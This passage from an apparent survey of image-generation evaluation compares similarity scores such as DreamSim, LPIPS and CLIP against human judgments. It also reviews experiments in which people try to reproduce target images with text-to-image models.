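### How DreamSim combines and tunes three networks

DreamSim joins the vectors from CLIP, DINO and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, into one longer vector. Its distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine between their joined vectors. Let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the distances from the reference to the two variations. If people chose the second one, the training loss is

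$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.05-(d_0-d_1)\bigr).$$

This loss is zero when the chosen variation is closer by at least 0.05, and positive otherwise. Fu and colleagues reduce it with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original network unchanged. The extra weights are about 0.67% of each model's size, which suits a training set of only 16,000 triplets.

They then counted how often each score favoured the variation that people had chosen, on 2,120 triplets that they had kept out of the training:

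| Score | Agreement with people on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| PSNR | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| CLIP (best version) | 83.1% |
| DISTS | 86.0% |
| OpenCLIP (best version) | 87.6% |
| DINO (best version) | 90.1% |
| CLIP, DINO and OpenCLIP joined, without tuning | 90.8% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so PSNR and SSIM are nearly useless here. DISTS beat CLIP, although DISTS was designed to compare textures and damaged copies. CLIP's weak result makes sense if its training mainly taught it to separate things that people describe differently, since all three images in a triplet come from the same short description.

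Most of DreamSim's advantage comes from tuning on human judgments. Combining the networks without tuning improved on DINO alone by only 0.7 points, and tuning added another 5.4. OpenCLIP tuned by itself reached 95.5%.

DreamSim's 96.2% applies only to questions on which everyone agreed. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) asked people which of three generated images looked most different overall, and kept the questions on which they disagreed. DreamSim's answer matched a randomly chosen person's 65.1% of the time, and LPIPS's matched 53.9% of the time. Guessing would match 33.3% of the time, and disagreement between people limits how high any score can go. Across all the questions in that dataset, two people agreed 67.5% of the time on average. DreamSim may therefore predict a person's judgment of overall similarity nearly as well as another person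 would, but much less reliably than the 96.2% suggests.

By design, NIGHTS also leaves out differences between individuals. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) tunes DreamSim to one person at a time to capture these differences. The tuned versions' rank correlation with each person's judgments averaged only 0.31. Adding a model of the person's brain responses raised the average to 0.38.

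### The emphasis on foreground objects

Fu and colleagues studied what DreamSim responds to by altering the test images and counting how often its choice changed. Mirroring the reference image had the least effect, and removing colour, shading or structure had more. Replacing the foreground object in each picture with random noise changed the choice more often than replacing the background did.

They also compared DreamSim's choices with those of simple rules. On NIGHTS, DreamSim agreed 71.7% of the time with a rule that picks the image with the closer foreground colours, and 65.4% with a rule that uses background colours. LPIPS agreed slightly more often with the background rule (62.0%) than with the foreground rule (60.6%).

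A test on ordinary photographs gives a less clear-cut result. A rule that compared how much of each picture different kinds of object occupy agreed with DreamSim's choices 58.7% of the time, with DINO's 58.3% and with LPIPS's 53.8%. A similar rule for backgrounds such as sky and road agreed with DreamSim 59.5% of the time and with LPIPS 61.3%. DreamSim thus gives more weight to objects than LPIPS does, but backgrounds also affect its choices.

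*Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) calls this emphasis a "foreground clarity bias", because flaws in prominent objects lower the score more than flaws in the background. This bias would suit the woman who wants a picture of her father's boat, but would be less suitable for someone who wants a particular mountain range and doesn't mind which people are in the foreground.

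However, DreamSim captures more than an image's subject. When the researchers used photographs to search a collection of sketches, one photograph showed a small boat in the corner. DreamSim found a sketch with a small boat in the corner, while DINO and OpenCLIP did not match the position. People also preferred DreamSim's matches in a search of 30,000 pictures of objects in many artistic styles, choosing them 36.8% of the time, compared with 28.7% for OpenCLIP's and 19.5% for DINO's.

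Stable Diffusion 1.4 often drew people badly, so Fu and colleagues excluded categories such as "man" and "baby" from NIGHTS. Human faces appear in less than 0.5% of the dataset, and the researchers regard pictures of people as outside its scope. DreamSim's high agreement on NIGHTS therefore doesn't show that it would work well on the clothed people in FashionEdit.

Tuning on NIGHTS raised the networks' agreement with people on the small distorted patches used to develop LPIPS, but lowered it on the THINGS dataset. In THINGS, people pick the odd one out among three different objects, which mostly tests semantic similarity. Untuned CLIP and OpenCLIP did best on this dataset.

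### How each score responds to a change

The table shows how each score is expected to change when an output differs from the target in just one way. All scores are expressed as similarities, so a rise in LPIPS or DreamSim distance appears as a fall. The entries are predictions based on how the scores work and on the tests above; nobody has measured these exact cases.

| Change from the target | Agreement lost | PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS | CLIP | DINO | DreamSim |
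|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scene shifts slightly sideways | Low-level | PSNR and SSIM fall sharply, LPIPS less | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Falls slightly |
| The red boat becomes blue | Low-level | PSNR and LPIPS fall; SSIM may not if the brightness is the same | Falls somewhat | Falls slightly | Falls clearly |
| The sitting dog lies down | Mid-level | All fall | Falls slightly | Falls clearly | Falls clearly |
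| Four boats appear instead of three | Mid-level | All fall, mainly around the extra boat | Falls slightly | Falls slightly | Falls somewhat |
| A wheelbarrow replaces the boat | Semantic | May stay high if colours and outlines match | Falls sharply | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

The pose entry for DINO draws on *InstructBooth* (2023), which shows a three-legged teddy bear scoring higher than a well-formed bear in a new pose. These examples were chosen to make that point, so they show only that this can happen. The entries for number are the least certain. DreamSim should do better than the others on number because its training triplets include differences in number, but its loss does not specifically reward counting.

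Differences between these scores matter more for single images than for averages. *What Comes Next?* (2026) evaluates AI systems that continue illustrated stories, and compares about 28,000 generated images with the actual next page. Across 32 system configurations, average DreamSim distance and average CLIP similarity had a correlation of −0.98, so either would rank the systems in almost the same order. This is partly because DreamSim contains CLIP, and partly because averaging hides differences on individual images. Those differences still matter to someone choosing between two attempts at one picture.

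### Newer encoders and scores from several layers

Researchers now have stronger networks than the original CLIP and DINO. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) presents a larger successor to DINO. Long training tends to degrade the vectors for individual patches, and DINOv3 uses a technique called Gram anchoring to preserve them. SigLIP 2, like CLIP, learns to match images with text. According to *RADIO1D* (2026), SigLIP 2 concentrates information about the whole image in three of its tokens, whereas DINOv3's patch vectors follow the shapes of objects across the picture.

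DINOv3 is therefore well suited to comparing parts of images. *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) uses it, together with SigLIP 2, to compare only the region that contains the subject, averaging the cosines of corresponding patches. This keeps a matching background from raising the score, but comparing corresponding patches works there because a program has already warped one image to line up with the other. With separately generated images, comparing patches in place would bring back the problem of the moved boat.

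A newer network doesn't necessarily match human judgment more closely. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) compares distances in SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, with human ones on three datasets. The rank correlations were 0.89 (on only 45 pairs), 0.64 and 0.50. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tests recent networks on both THINGS and NIGHTS, and finds that agreement with people about broad categories and agreement about fine visual detail are separate properties.

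The final vector may not be the best one to compare, either. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) takes vectors from every block of 12 networks, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and keeps whichever best matches human judgments. ML-CLIPSim, the score that Ding and colleagues developed for compressed images, combines several layers instead. It leaves CLIP unchanged and computes

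$$S = \eta\sum_{l}\alpha_l s_l + (1-\eta)\,S_{\text{global}},$$

where $S_{\text{global}}$ is the usual CLIP cosine and $s_l$ is the average cosine between patches at the same position in layer $l$. Training sets the layer weights $\alpha_l$, which add up to 1, and the balance $\eta$, which lies between 0 and 1.

The training data contain no human judgments. Ding and colleagues made pairs of damaged copies with nearly equal PSNR and recorded which copy changed each of seven vision models' predictions less. The rank correlation with these results was 0.70 for ordinary CLIP similarity and 0.79 for ML-CLIPSim. Averaging the layers with equal weights was almost as good, so the improvement came mostly from including the layers rather than from learning their weights.

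ML-CLIPSim matched human ratings of damaged images better than CLIP on one dataset, with a rank correlation of 0.929 against 0.892, but slightly worse on another, with 0.734 against 0.744. Both datasets consist of aligned copies, and ML-CLIPSim's layer terms depend on that alignment. Only its global term, which is ordinary CLIP similarity, can compare a target with a separately generated picture without requiring alignment.

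Wang and Nitzan's team addresses the problem in the three-axis example with TPIPS, a score that takes two images and a phrase such as "lighting" or "dog pose" and measures similarity in that respect alone. They trained it by tuning a vision-language model on about a million human votes. For each set of three images, people picked the odd one out in colour, pose, background and so on, and often gave different answers for different features.

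LPIPS and DreamSim give the same pair of images the same score regardless of the question, and they matched people's answers 46.2% and 50.5% of the time, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, reached 58.4% when prompted about each feature. TPIPS reached 64.7%, not far below the 67.5% agreement between people. A version that compares several internal layers, as LPIPS does, did no better than one that compares a single final vector (63.8% and 64.1%).

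With TPIPS, the magazine's art director could ask for similarity in colour and the woman with the card could ask about the boat, but both would have to know which feature matters to them and put it into words. The score also doesn't fully separate features. For a picture of two ducks and the phrase "number of objects", other pairs of ducks score higher than pairs of anything else.

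## Experiments in which people try to reproduce a target image

All of these scores need a target image. An experimenter can supply one by showing a person an image, asking the person to recreate it with a text-to-image system, and scoring each attempt by its similarity to the original. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* (2025) calls this task image regeneration. A typical session has four steps:

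1. The participant sees the target, which stays on the screen.
2. The participant describes it in a prompt, and the system generates an image from those words alone.
3. The participant compares the image with the target, changes the prompt and tries again.
4. A program, or a separate group of people, judges how close each attempt came.

This design guarantees that the user has a target, that an image can express it, and that it doesn't change during the experiment. But participants don't actually want the picture. They can also check every detail of the target while they write, whereas the woman describing her father's boat has to rely on memory. Her mental picture probably doesn't specify every cloud and pebble, but a target image does, and a similarity score may depend on them.

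Three large studies asked people to reproduce a target image. *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) turned the task into an online game. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare two generations of OpenAI's image model. Vafa and colleagues used it to test whether people can obtain images that a model can certainly produce.

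| | Vodrahalli and Zou | Jahani and colleagues | Vafa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,250 unpaid players | 1,893 paid participants | 277 paid participants |
| Targets | 191, from Wikipedia or generated by AI | 15 stock images | 554, generated by the model under test |
| Systems | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 | Ten models |
| Prompts per target | About 9 on average | At least 10 | 5 |
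| Main measure | CLIP similarity, rescaled to 0–100 | CLIP similarity, averaged over 10 images | Ratings by other people |

### A game scored by similarity

The game ran from March to May 2023, with three new target images a day. Players typed a prompt for what the image should contain and could add another for what it should leave out. After each attempt, they saw the new image and a score out of 100, which Vodrahalli and Zou computed from the CLIP embeddings of that image and the target. The researchers recorded 51,026 interactions, each consisting of a prompt and the image it produced. They did not track players from one day to the next, so the count of 2,250 players may include some people more than once.

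About 85% of the interactions were attempts to reproduce AI-generated targets, which the researchers made from prompts that Stable Diffusion users had shared. The other targets were mostly pictures from Wikipedia, with their captions serving as the original prompts. Players could not change the seed, so everyone who typed the same prompt for a given target got the same picture, and nobody could succeed by trying different seeds. The researchers chose each target's seed by running the original prompt with 50 seeds and keeping the one whose output came closest to the target. This gave players an advantage that ordinary users lack.

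Players' average score rose from 56.7 on the first prompt to 73.0 on the last, but a new prompt raised the score only 48.6% of the time. It left the score within a point of the previous one 10.2% of the time, so it must have lowered the score about 41% of the time. Players chose when to stop. If many stopped after a good result, the average last score would be high even if they had learned little about prompting.

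Players reached high scores with very different prompts. Their last prompts differed from one another about as much as their first, and each player tended to keep revising one basic description. It is hard to tell from a prompt's wording how close its output will be to a given target, which is a reason to compare the images directly.

### Steerability as an expected number of prompts

Vodrahalli and Zou measure steerability, or how well users can get a model to produce a particular output, by the expected number of prompts a player needs to reach an adequate score. A lower number is better. To estimate it, they divide the scores into five bands (0–20, 21–40, 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100) and count how often players move from each band to each other band with their next prompt.

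These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a player whose latest score is in band $i$ gets a score in band $j$ next. If $h_i$ is the expected number of further prompts needed to reach the top band, then $h_5=0$, and for the other bands

$$h_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{4} P_{ij}\,h_j .$$

The 1 stands for the next prompt, and the sum is the expected number of prompts the player will need after it. Vodrahalli and Zou estimate the answer by simulating many players, each starting with a randomly drawn first score.

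Suppose there were only three bands. After each prompt, a player in the low band stays there 60% of the time and moves to the middle 40% of the time. A player in the middle band falls back 20% of the time, stays 50% and reaches the top 30%. The expected numbers of further prompts needed to reach the top are then $h_{\text{low}} = 1 + 0.6h_{\text{low}} + 0.4h_{\text{mid}}$ and $h_{\text{mid}} = 1 + 0.2h_{\text{low}} + 0.5h_{\text{mid}}$. Solving these equations gives 5 prompts from the middle band and 7.5 from the low one.

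The chain includes every step taken by players who gave up, whereas averaging the number of prompts among successful players would ignore them. However, it assumes that they would have progressed at the same rate as players with similar scores who continued. If people quit because they had run out of ideas, the real number of prompts is higher than the estimate. The chain also assumes that players don't learn, since a player's tenth prompt has the same chance of success as the second from the same band.

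By this measure, targets showing cities, nature, famous people or landmarks needed the fewest prompts, and AI-generated, fantasy and art images needed the most. Vodrahalli and Zou suggest that this is because Stable Diffusion learned mainly from real-world pictures, and because the prompts behind AI art often name artists or styles that players don't know. Knowing the subject seemed to help. When the target showed a famous person or landmark, players who used a key word such as the person's name needed fewer prompts than those who never did.

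The ranking of image types depends on the measure used, though. Nature images had the lowest average score of any category, at 53.8, but were among the most steerable. This may be because the average score counts every attempt, so a difficult target with many attempts lowers it a lot, while the steerability figure gives each target equal weight.

### How much of the improvement comes from users

In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without the participant's knowledge. Each person tried to copy one stock image, such as a marketing picture or an architectural photograph, and had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone who finished received $4, and those whose best image scored in the top 20% received another $8.

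Instead of choosing one good seed, the researchers generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their CLIP similarities to the target:

$$q(p) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} s(x_g, x_k),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$ are the images from prompt $p$. This makes the result depend less on luck. It also means that the figure describes the prompt, not the particular picture on the participant's screen. Someone who gets one excellent picture from a mediocre prompt may be perfectly happy with it, but the average will still be mediocre.

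People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people using DALL-E 2 (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), a small difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. The estimated gain was about 0.022 at the bottom of the range of scores and 0.011 at the top. People using DALL-E 3 also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably added description.

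The improvement could therefore come from the model, from the prompts, or from both. To separate them, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts again on both models. If $Q(m,p)$ is the average score when model $m$ receives prompts $p$, the total gain is

$$Q(3,p_3)-Q(2,p_2) = \underbrace{Q(3,p_2)-Q(2,p_2)}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{Q(3,p_3)-Q(3,p_2)}_{\text{changed prompts}},$$

where $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the prompts that people wrote while using DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. The table gives each combination's score relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

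| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model added 0.0084, or 51% of the total improvement. The changed prompts account for the other 49%. A company that tested DALL-E 3 only with old prompts would have missed about half of the improvement its users achieved.

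But the split depends on the order of the calculation. Changing the prompts first, while keeping DALL-E 2, adds only 0.0020, which could easily be due to chance. Changing the model accounts for the remaining 0.0144, or 88%. Neither order is more correct. Much of the gain appeared only when the better model and the more detailed prompts were combined, and the 51–49 split counts all of that shared gain as an effect of the prompts. The estimate for the prompts is also fairly uncertain (p = 0.024), so "about half" is as precise as the result allows.

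### Rewriting prompts, with and without a target

When GPT-4 rewrote their prompts, DALL-E 3 users scored only 0.0069 higher than DALL-E 2 users. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's gain over DALL-E 2 (confidence interval 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 often added details or subtly changed the meaning. If the target shows an empty beach, adding seagulls to the prompt makes the output less similar to it, even if the seagulls make the image more appealing.

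The journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds a second experiment, from the summer of 2025, in which 1,857 people used the same three systems to design logos from short briefs. One brief, for a family brewery, required a pine tree, hops and barley. Because there was no target image, the researchers could not compute similarity. Instead, they had a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare nearly 21 million pairs of logos. They turned its choices into quality scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each item a strength so that stronger items tend to win comparisons.

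In this experiment, about 93% of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 came from the model and 7% from changed prompts. Rewriting prompts had an estimated effect of a 3.2% improvement, with a confidence interval from −5.6% to 12.1%, so it did no detectable harm.

The same rewriting system thus seems to hurt results when people have to copy an image, but not when they have a brief. A researcher who used only the copying task would conclude that users are better off without the system, which may be wrong for users who want something less specific than a target image. The experiments also measured success differently, so the difference in results may not be due to the task alone. The researchers tried to check the language model's choices against people's, but people disagreed too much about the logos. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was below 0.6 for many briefs, and near zero or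 negative for several.

### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

When someone fails to reproduce a stock photograph, the model may be unable to draw it, or the person may not have found the right words. Running prompts on two models doesn't show which explanation is right, since a better model may both be able to draw a wider range of pictures and respond better to the same words.

Vafa and colleagues separate these explanations mathematically. Let $S_m$ be the set of all images that model $m$ can produce. For a particular user, let $x^*$ be the best of all possible images, $x_m^*$ the best image in $S_m$, and $x$ the image that the user ends up with. The reward that the user loses is

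$$r(x^*)-r(x) = \underbrace{r(x^*)-r(x_m^*)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r(x_m^*)-r(x)}_{\text{steerability gap}} .$$

Suppose the woman who wants a picture of the boat would give a perfect picture a reward of 0, the best picture the model could make −2, and the one she gets −5. Her picture falls 5 points short of perfect. Two of those points are the producibility gap, which no prompt could have closed. The other 3 are the steerability gap, which arose because her prompts did not lead to the best picture the model could make.

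Normally nobody can calculate the two gaps, because finding $x_m^*$ would mean searching through everything that the model can produce. Vafa and colleagues avoid the search by generating the target $x_g$ with the model itself and asking people to reproduce it with the same model. Under the ideal-point formula, the best possible reward is 0, and the best reward available from the model is

$$r(x_m^*) = -\min_{x'\in S_m} d(x_g,x') = -d(x_g,x_g) = 0,$$

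because $x_g$ is itself in $S_m$. The producibility gap is therefore zero, and the steerability gap is simply $d(x_g,x)$, the distance that people see between the target and the attempt.

The other two studies do not meet this condition. The models did not generate Jahani and colleagues' stock images or Vodrahalli and Zou's Wikipedia pictures. Players may also have been unable to reproduce the game's AI-generated targets, because the researchers made them with a different seed from the one they gave players, and with 50 denoising steps instead of 20. Low scores in those experiments could reflect either gap.

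Sampling targets from the model leaves out any images the model cannot produce. A model that always produced the same picture would have no steerability gap, but it would be useless to nearly everyone. Vafa and colleagues demonstrate a milder form of this problem by restricting one version of Stable Diffusion to a few seeds, which made targets easier to reproduce but reduced the range of images it could make. Each model also gets its own targets, so a model with a plain, predictable style may get easier ones. The researchers limit this difference by drawing the prompts for all the targets from one collection of detailed captions.

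### Results for ten models

The ten models range from DALL-E 2, released in 2022, to 2024 models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. They also include DALL-E 3 and two versions of Flux. Each participant made five attempts at each of two target images, with a new random seed for every attempt. In a separate test, letting people choose the seed made no significant difference. Vafa and colleagues then recruited other people to judge the 2,770 attempts and collected 18,550 ratings in four surveys.

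In the satisfaction survey, annotators rated 60% of the attempts as unsatisfactory. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with 10%. On a separate similarity scale from 0 to 10, Luma Labs' Photon-flash scored highest and DALL-E 2 scored lowest. The producibility gap can't explain DALL-E 2's result, because DALL-E 2 had generated all the targets used to test it.

The 60% includes people's first attempts and any later ones that went wrong, so it is not the share of users who would have left dissatisfied. A real user can discard those attempts and keep the best one. Someone who makes four poor pictures and then a very good one contributes four unsatisfactory ratings but still ends up with the picture they wanted.

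The researchers also tested whether people got closer to the target with practice. Three annotators compared each first attempt with the fifth, and the majority judged the fifth to be closer 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if further attempts had made no difference. The result ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion 3 to 74% for Photon-flash. The best of the five attempts was a clearer improvement on the first, with a DreamSim score 23% higher on average. However, a program that reworded the first prompt without seeing the target achieved about half of that gain.

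A fourth survey was meant to show whether the prompts or the models were at fault. Annotators saw a prompt, the target and the image the model had made from the prompt, and judged which image the prompt described better. If the prompt correctly describes the target as a red boat seen from the front, but the model draws the boat from behind, the prompt fits the target better than the model's image, and the model is probably more at fault than the user. Annotators judged that the prompt described the target better for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts.

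Annotators who have to choose between two images will pick the target about half the time if the prompt is vague enough to suit both equally well, so the first figure, which is near 50%, doesn't show that the models ignored what people wrote. The rise to 62% is more informative, because it suggests that people's descriptions of the target improved faster than the images did. The standard errors for individual models are about six or seven percentage points, too large to rank most of them on this measure.

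### Who judged the results

Vafa and colleagues took their satisfaction ratings from outside annotators rather than from the people who wrote the prompts. The annotators saw two images side by side and knew nothing else about the task, so asking how satisfied they were was almost the same as asking again how similar the images were. The prompt writers knew which details were hard to get right and how much worse the earlier attempts were. They might have been more pleased with the result or more frustrated by it, and the study doesn't show which.

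In a smaller version of their game, Vodrahalli and Zou paid 140 people to play with 51 of the targets and rate each of their own images from 1 to 10. Steerability changed little for most types of image when recalculated from these ratings. *CLPIPS* also uses people's judgments of their own work. Its 20 participants each refined their prompts ten times for each of ten targets, then ranked the results by similarity to the target. In both studies, however, people judged how well they had copied a picture that someone else had chosen.

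Researchers have to give up the assigned target if they want people to judge whether they got what they wanted. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) had 128 participants choose their own goals. Their system asks questions with pictures as answers, such as whether an app icon for a hiking club should show a mountain or a boot, and writes the prompt from the user's choices. Participants rated the results as 19.8% better aligned with their intentions than those of ordinary prompting. This figure can't be checked against a target image, but the participants were judging the results against their own intentions. Wen and colleagues also found that the questions helped people discover preferences that they could not put into words at first. People can't discover their preferences this way in image regeneration, because the goal is set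 in advance.

### Skilled users and newer models

How closely people can reproduce a target also depends on who they are. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025) finds that 50 professional artists made more accurate copies than laypeople of similar age and background when both groups used the same text-to-image system. A score from an image regeneration experiment therefore reflects both the system and the people recruited to use it.

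*AtelierEval* (2026) measures this difference on newer systems. In 120 of its tasks, 24 novices, 24 skilled users and eight AI models tried to reproduce a target image. They wrote one prompt per image without seeing any output. The researchers ran every prompt four times on each image system and kept the best result. An AI judge then checked whether the prompt mentioned, and the image showed, each item on a list of the target's features, such as objects, positions and style. The researchers used this checklist instead of computing image similarity.

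| Who wrote the prompt | Features in the prompt | Features in GPT-Image-1's image | Features in Flux Pro's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40.4% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| Skilled users | 71.3% | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.6% | 76.5% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 77.5% | 57.3% |

The AI models' figures are for a version of the task in which the researchers told them to reason about the prompt in a structured way. When GPT-Image-1 generated the images, these models reproduced more of the target's features than skilled people did, although the models' prompts mentioned fewer of them.

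Novices did about equally well with both image systems, while skilled users did 17 points better with GPT-Image-1. This fits Jahani and colleagues' finding that detailed prompts improved results only with the model that could follow them. Researchers who recruited only novices might conclude that the two systems are about equally good at reproducing a target.

GPT-Image-1 rewrites prompts internally, as DALL-E 3 did in 2023. In this test it still beat Flux Pro, which doesn't rewrite them. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewriting, but it does show that a system with built-in rewriting can reproduce targets well.

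The newest image system in *AtelierEval* is Gemini 3 Pro Image, from 2025. Across all the benchmark's tasks, including those without a target image, skilled users' images passed 84.9% of the checks with this system and 65.4% with the much older SDXL. Novices' images passed 58.2% with Gemini and 46.3% with SDXL. Both groups did better with the newer system, but a large gap remained between them.

Evidence from a 2026 model suggests that rewriting prompts can now help a great deal. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests image models on difficult written tasks, such as rendering text correctly and following instructions that contradict ordinary experience. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the image model's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. PromptEnhancer-32B, which was designed for rewriting prompts, made almost no difference. The 58% loss from 2023 should therefore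 not be taken as a general result about rewriting. But *GenOlympiad* did not test copying a target image, where even a sensible addition to the prompt can make the match worse.

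## How closely similarity scores agree with human ratings

Measuring satisfaction by image similarity assumes that a computed score ranks images as people do. Tests of LPIPS on small distorted patches, and of DreamSim on sets of images about which all raters agreed, support this assumption. Images that people make when trying to reproduce a target are a harder test. They are also a more relevant one, because these are the images researchers use the scores to judge.

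On single images, the better similarity scores have correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 with human judgments. When researchers average over many images from each system, correlations can reach 0.9.

### Ratings and rankings of single images

In the paid version of their game, Vodrahalli and Zou had 140 players rate their own images from 1 to 10. The Pearson correlation between these ratings and the game's CLIP-based score was 0.579. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The appendix gives 0.597 for what seems to be the same comparison, perhaps because someone swapped two digits. With either figure, the score accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings, because that share is the square of the correlation.

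Vodrahalli and Zou blame the imperfect correlation on noise in the ratings and flaws in CLIP's embeddings. Other features of the test could also have raised or lowered it. Players may use the rating scale differently, with one giving a 6 where another would give an 8, which lowers a correlation calculated over all the players together. Differences between targets can raise it. If everyone does well on a fly sitting on a leaf and badly on an elaborate fantasy scene, the scores and the ratings will both be higher for the fly, even if the score doesn't distinguish good attempts at the fly from poor ones.

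The players probably also knew their scores when they rated the images. The interface was nearly identical to the public game's, which showed the score after every attempt. Players also earned a bonus of 10 to 50 cents for each target on which they got a perfect score, so some may have rated their images with the score in mind.

Asking people to rank their own attempts at a single target, as in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, avoids the problems with rating scales and with targets that differ in difficulty. In late 2024, twenty university students each used Stable Diffusion 3 to try to reproduce ten target images, making ten attempts at each. Every target showed an astronaut, a cat, a man, a robot or a woman. They then dragged the ten results for each target into order, from most to least similar to it.

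The researchers split the students into four groups of five and gave each group a different similarity score: LPIPS, a smaller CLIP model (B/32), a larger one (L/14) or a perceptual hash. The students learned how their group's score worked and had to pass a short quiz. For half of the targets, they saw the score after each attempt, in green if it had improved and in red if it had got worse.

To measure agreement, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which treats the person and the score as two raters of the same images. One version of the ICC describes how well a single rater matches the other. Another describes how reliable the *average* of the two raters would be, and gives higher figures. The published confidence intervals fit the version for averages. When both raters rank the same images without ties, that version follows from the ordinary rank correlation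 $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{ICC}}{2-\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

The last column of the table uses this formula to convert the published figures.

| Score | ICC | 95% confidence interval | Approximate rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.686 | 0.625 to 0.737 | 0.52 |
| CLIP (B/32) | 0.620 | 0.547 to 0.681 | 0.45 |
| CLIP (L/14) | 0.527 | 0.437 to 0.603 | 0.36 |
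| Perceptual hash | 0.250 | 0.104 to 0.372 | 0.14 |

The paper describes the agreement for LPIPS and both CLIP models as "moderate", and concludes that these scores can reasonably serve as proxies for human preferences. The rank correlations are less encouraging. For $n$ images, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6D}{n^3-n},$$

where $D$ is the total of the squared differences between each image's two ranks. Suppose someone makes five attempts at a target and ranks them from 1 to 5, and a program ranks the same images 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5. The differences are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 10, and $\rho$ is 0.5, about the same as for LPIPS. The person and the program agree on the order of seven of the ten possible pairs. But the program's favourite is the person's third choice, so a system that kept only the highest-scoring image would have thrown away the two that the person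 liked better.

### Why LPIPS may have beaten CLIP

LPIPS did best, which is surprising because CLIP had matched people's judgments much more often than LPIPS on the NIGHTS triplets. LPIPS also compares images position by position, which usually works badly for separately generated pictures.

The result may be due to the researchers using the same seed for every target and attempt, so that all the images started from the same random noise. This noise strongly influences pose and composition, so the attempts were probably laid out more like their targets than they would otherwise have been. Comparing corresponding positions, as LPIPS does, makes more sense when layouts are similar. Ordinary users don't have the right seed, so LPIPS would probably do worse for them.

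The larger CLIP model agreed with human rankings no better than the smaller one, but this comparison is less reliable than it looks. The two confidence intervals overlap, and they are probably too narrow, because they treat about 500 images as independent when only five people made and ranked them. Each score was also tested on different people and images, so one group may have ranked more carefully or made images that were easier to tell apart. Computing all four scores for all 2,000 images would have removed this problem.

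*CLPIPS* reports an ICC of 0.60 for LPIPS, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.43, using what appear to be the same 20 students' rankings. If the data are the same, the rank correlation with LPIPS was only about 0.40 for the 15 students in the other groups, compared with 0.52 for the five who had learned about LPIPS and seen its values. Seeing the score may have influenced how those five ranked their images, but a difference this size between such small groups could also be due to chance.

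Seeing a score did not significantly help people get closer to the target, as measured by the scores themselves (p = 0.15).

### Why people preferred their last attempt

*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* also reports that the changes in the scores over the ten attempts did not match which images people liked best. This part of the analysis leaves out the perceptual hash because it agreed so poorly with people's judgments.

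The average similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.053 from the first attempt to the tenth. From the seventh attempt onwards, the difference from the tenth was no longer statistically significant, and the paper concludes that progress levelled off at about that point. However, the students chose their tenth image as the most similar to the target in 44 of 150 cases and their ninth in 21. They chose each earlier attempt between 7 and 14 times. An even split would have been 15 each.

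Part of the mismatch arises because the score was described as having "levelled" when it probably kept rising. The estimated score was 0.018 higher on the tenth attempt than on the seventh, a third of the total improvement. But this can't explain why people chose the tenth image twice as often as the ninth, since the average scores for those two attempts differed by only 0.001.

The tenth images may have been better in ways that the scores did not capture. People may also have tended to favour their final result, and the researchers acknowledge that having a fixed number of attempts could have biased judgments of the later ones. Some students may also have used their last attempt to re-enter their best prompt. With a fixed seed, this would have produced an identical picture, and they could have placed the newer copy first.

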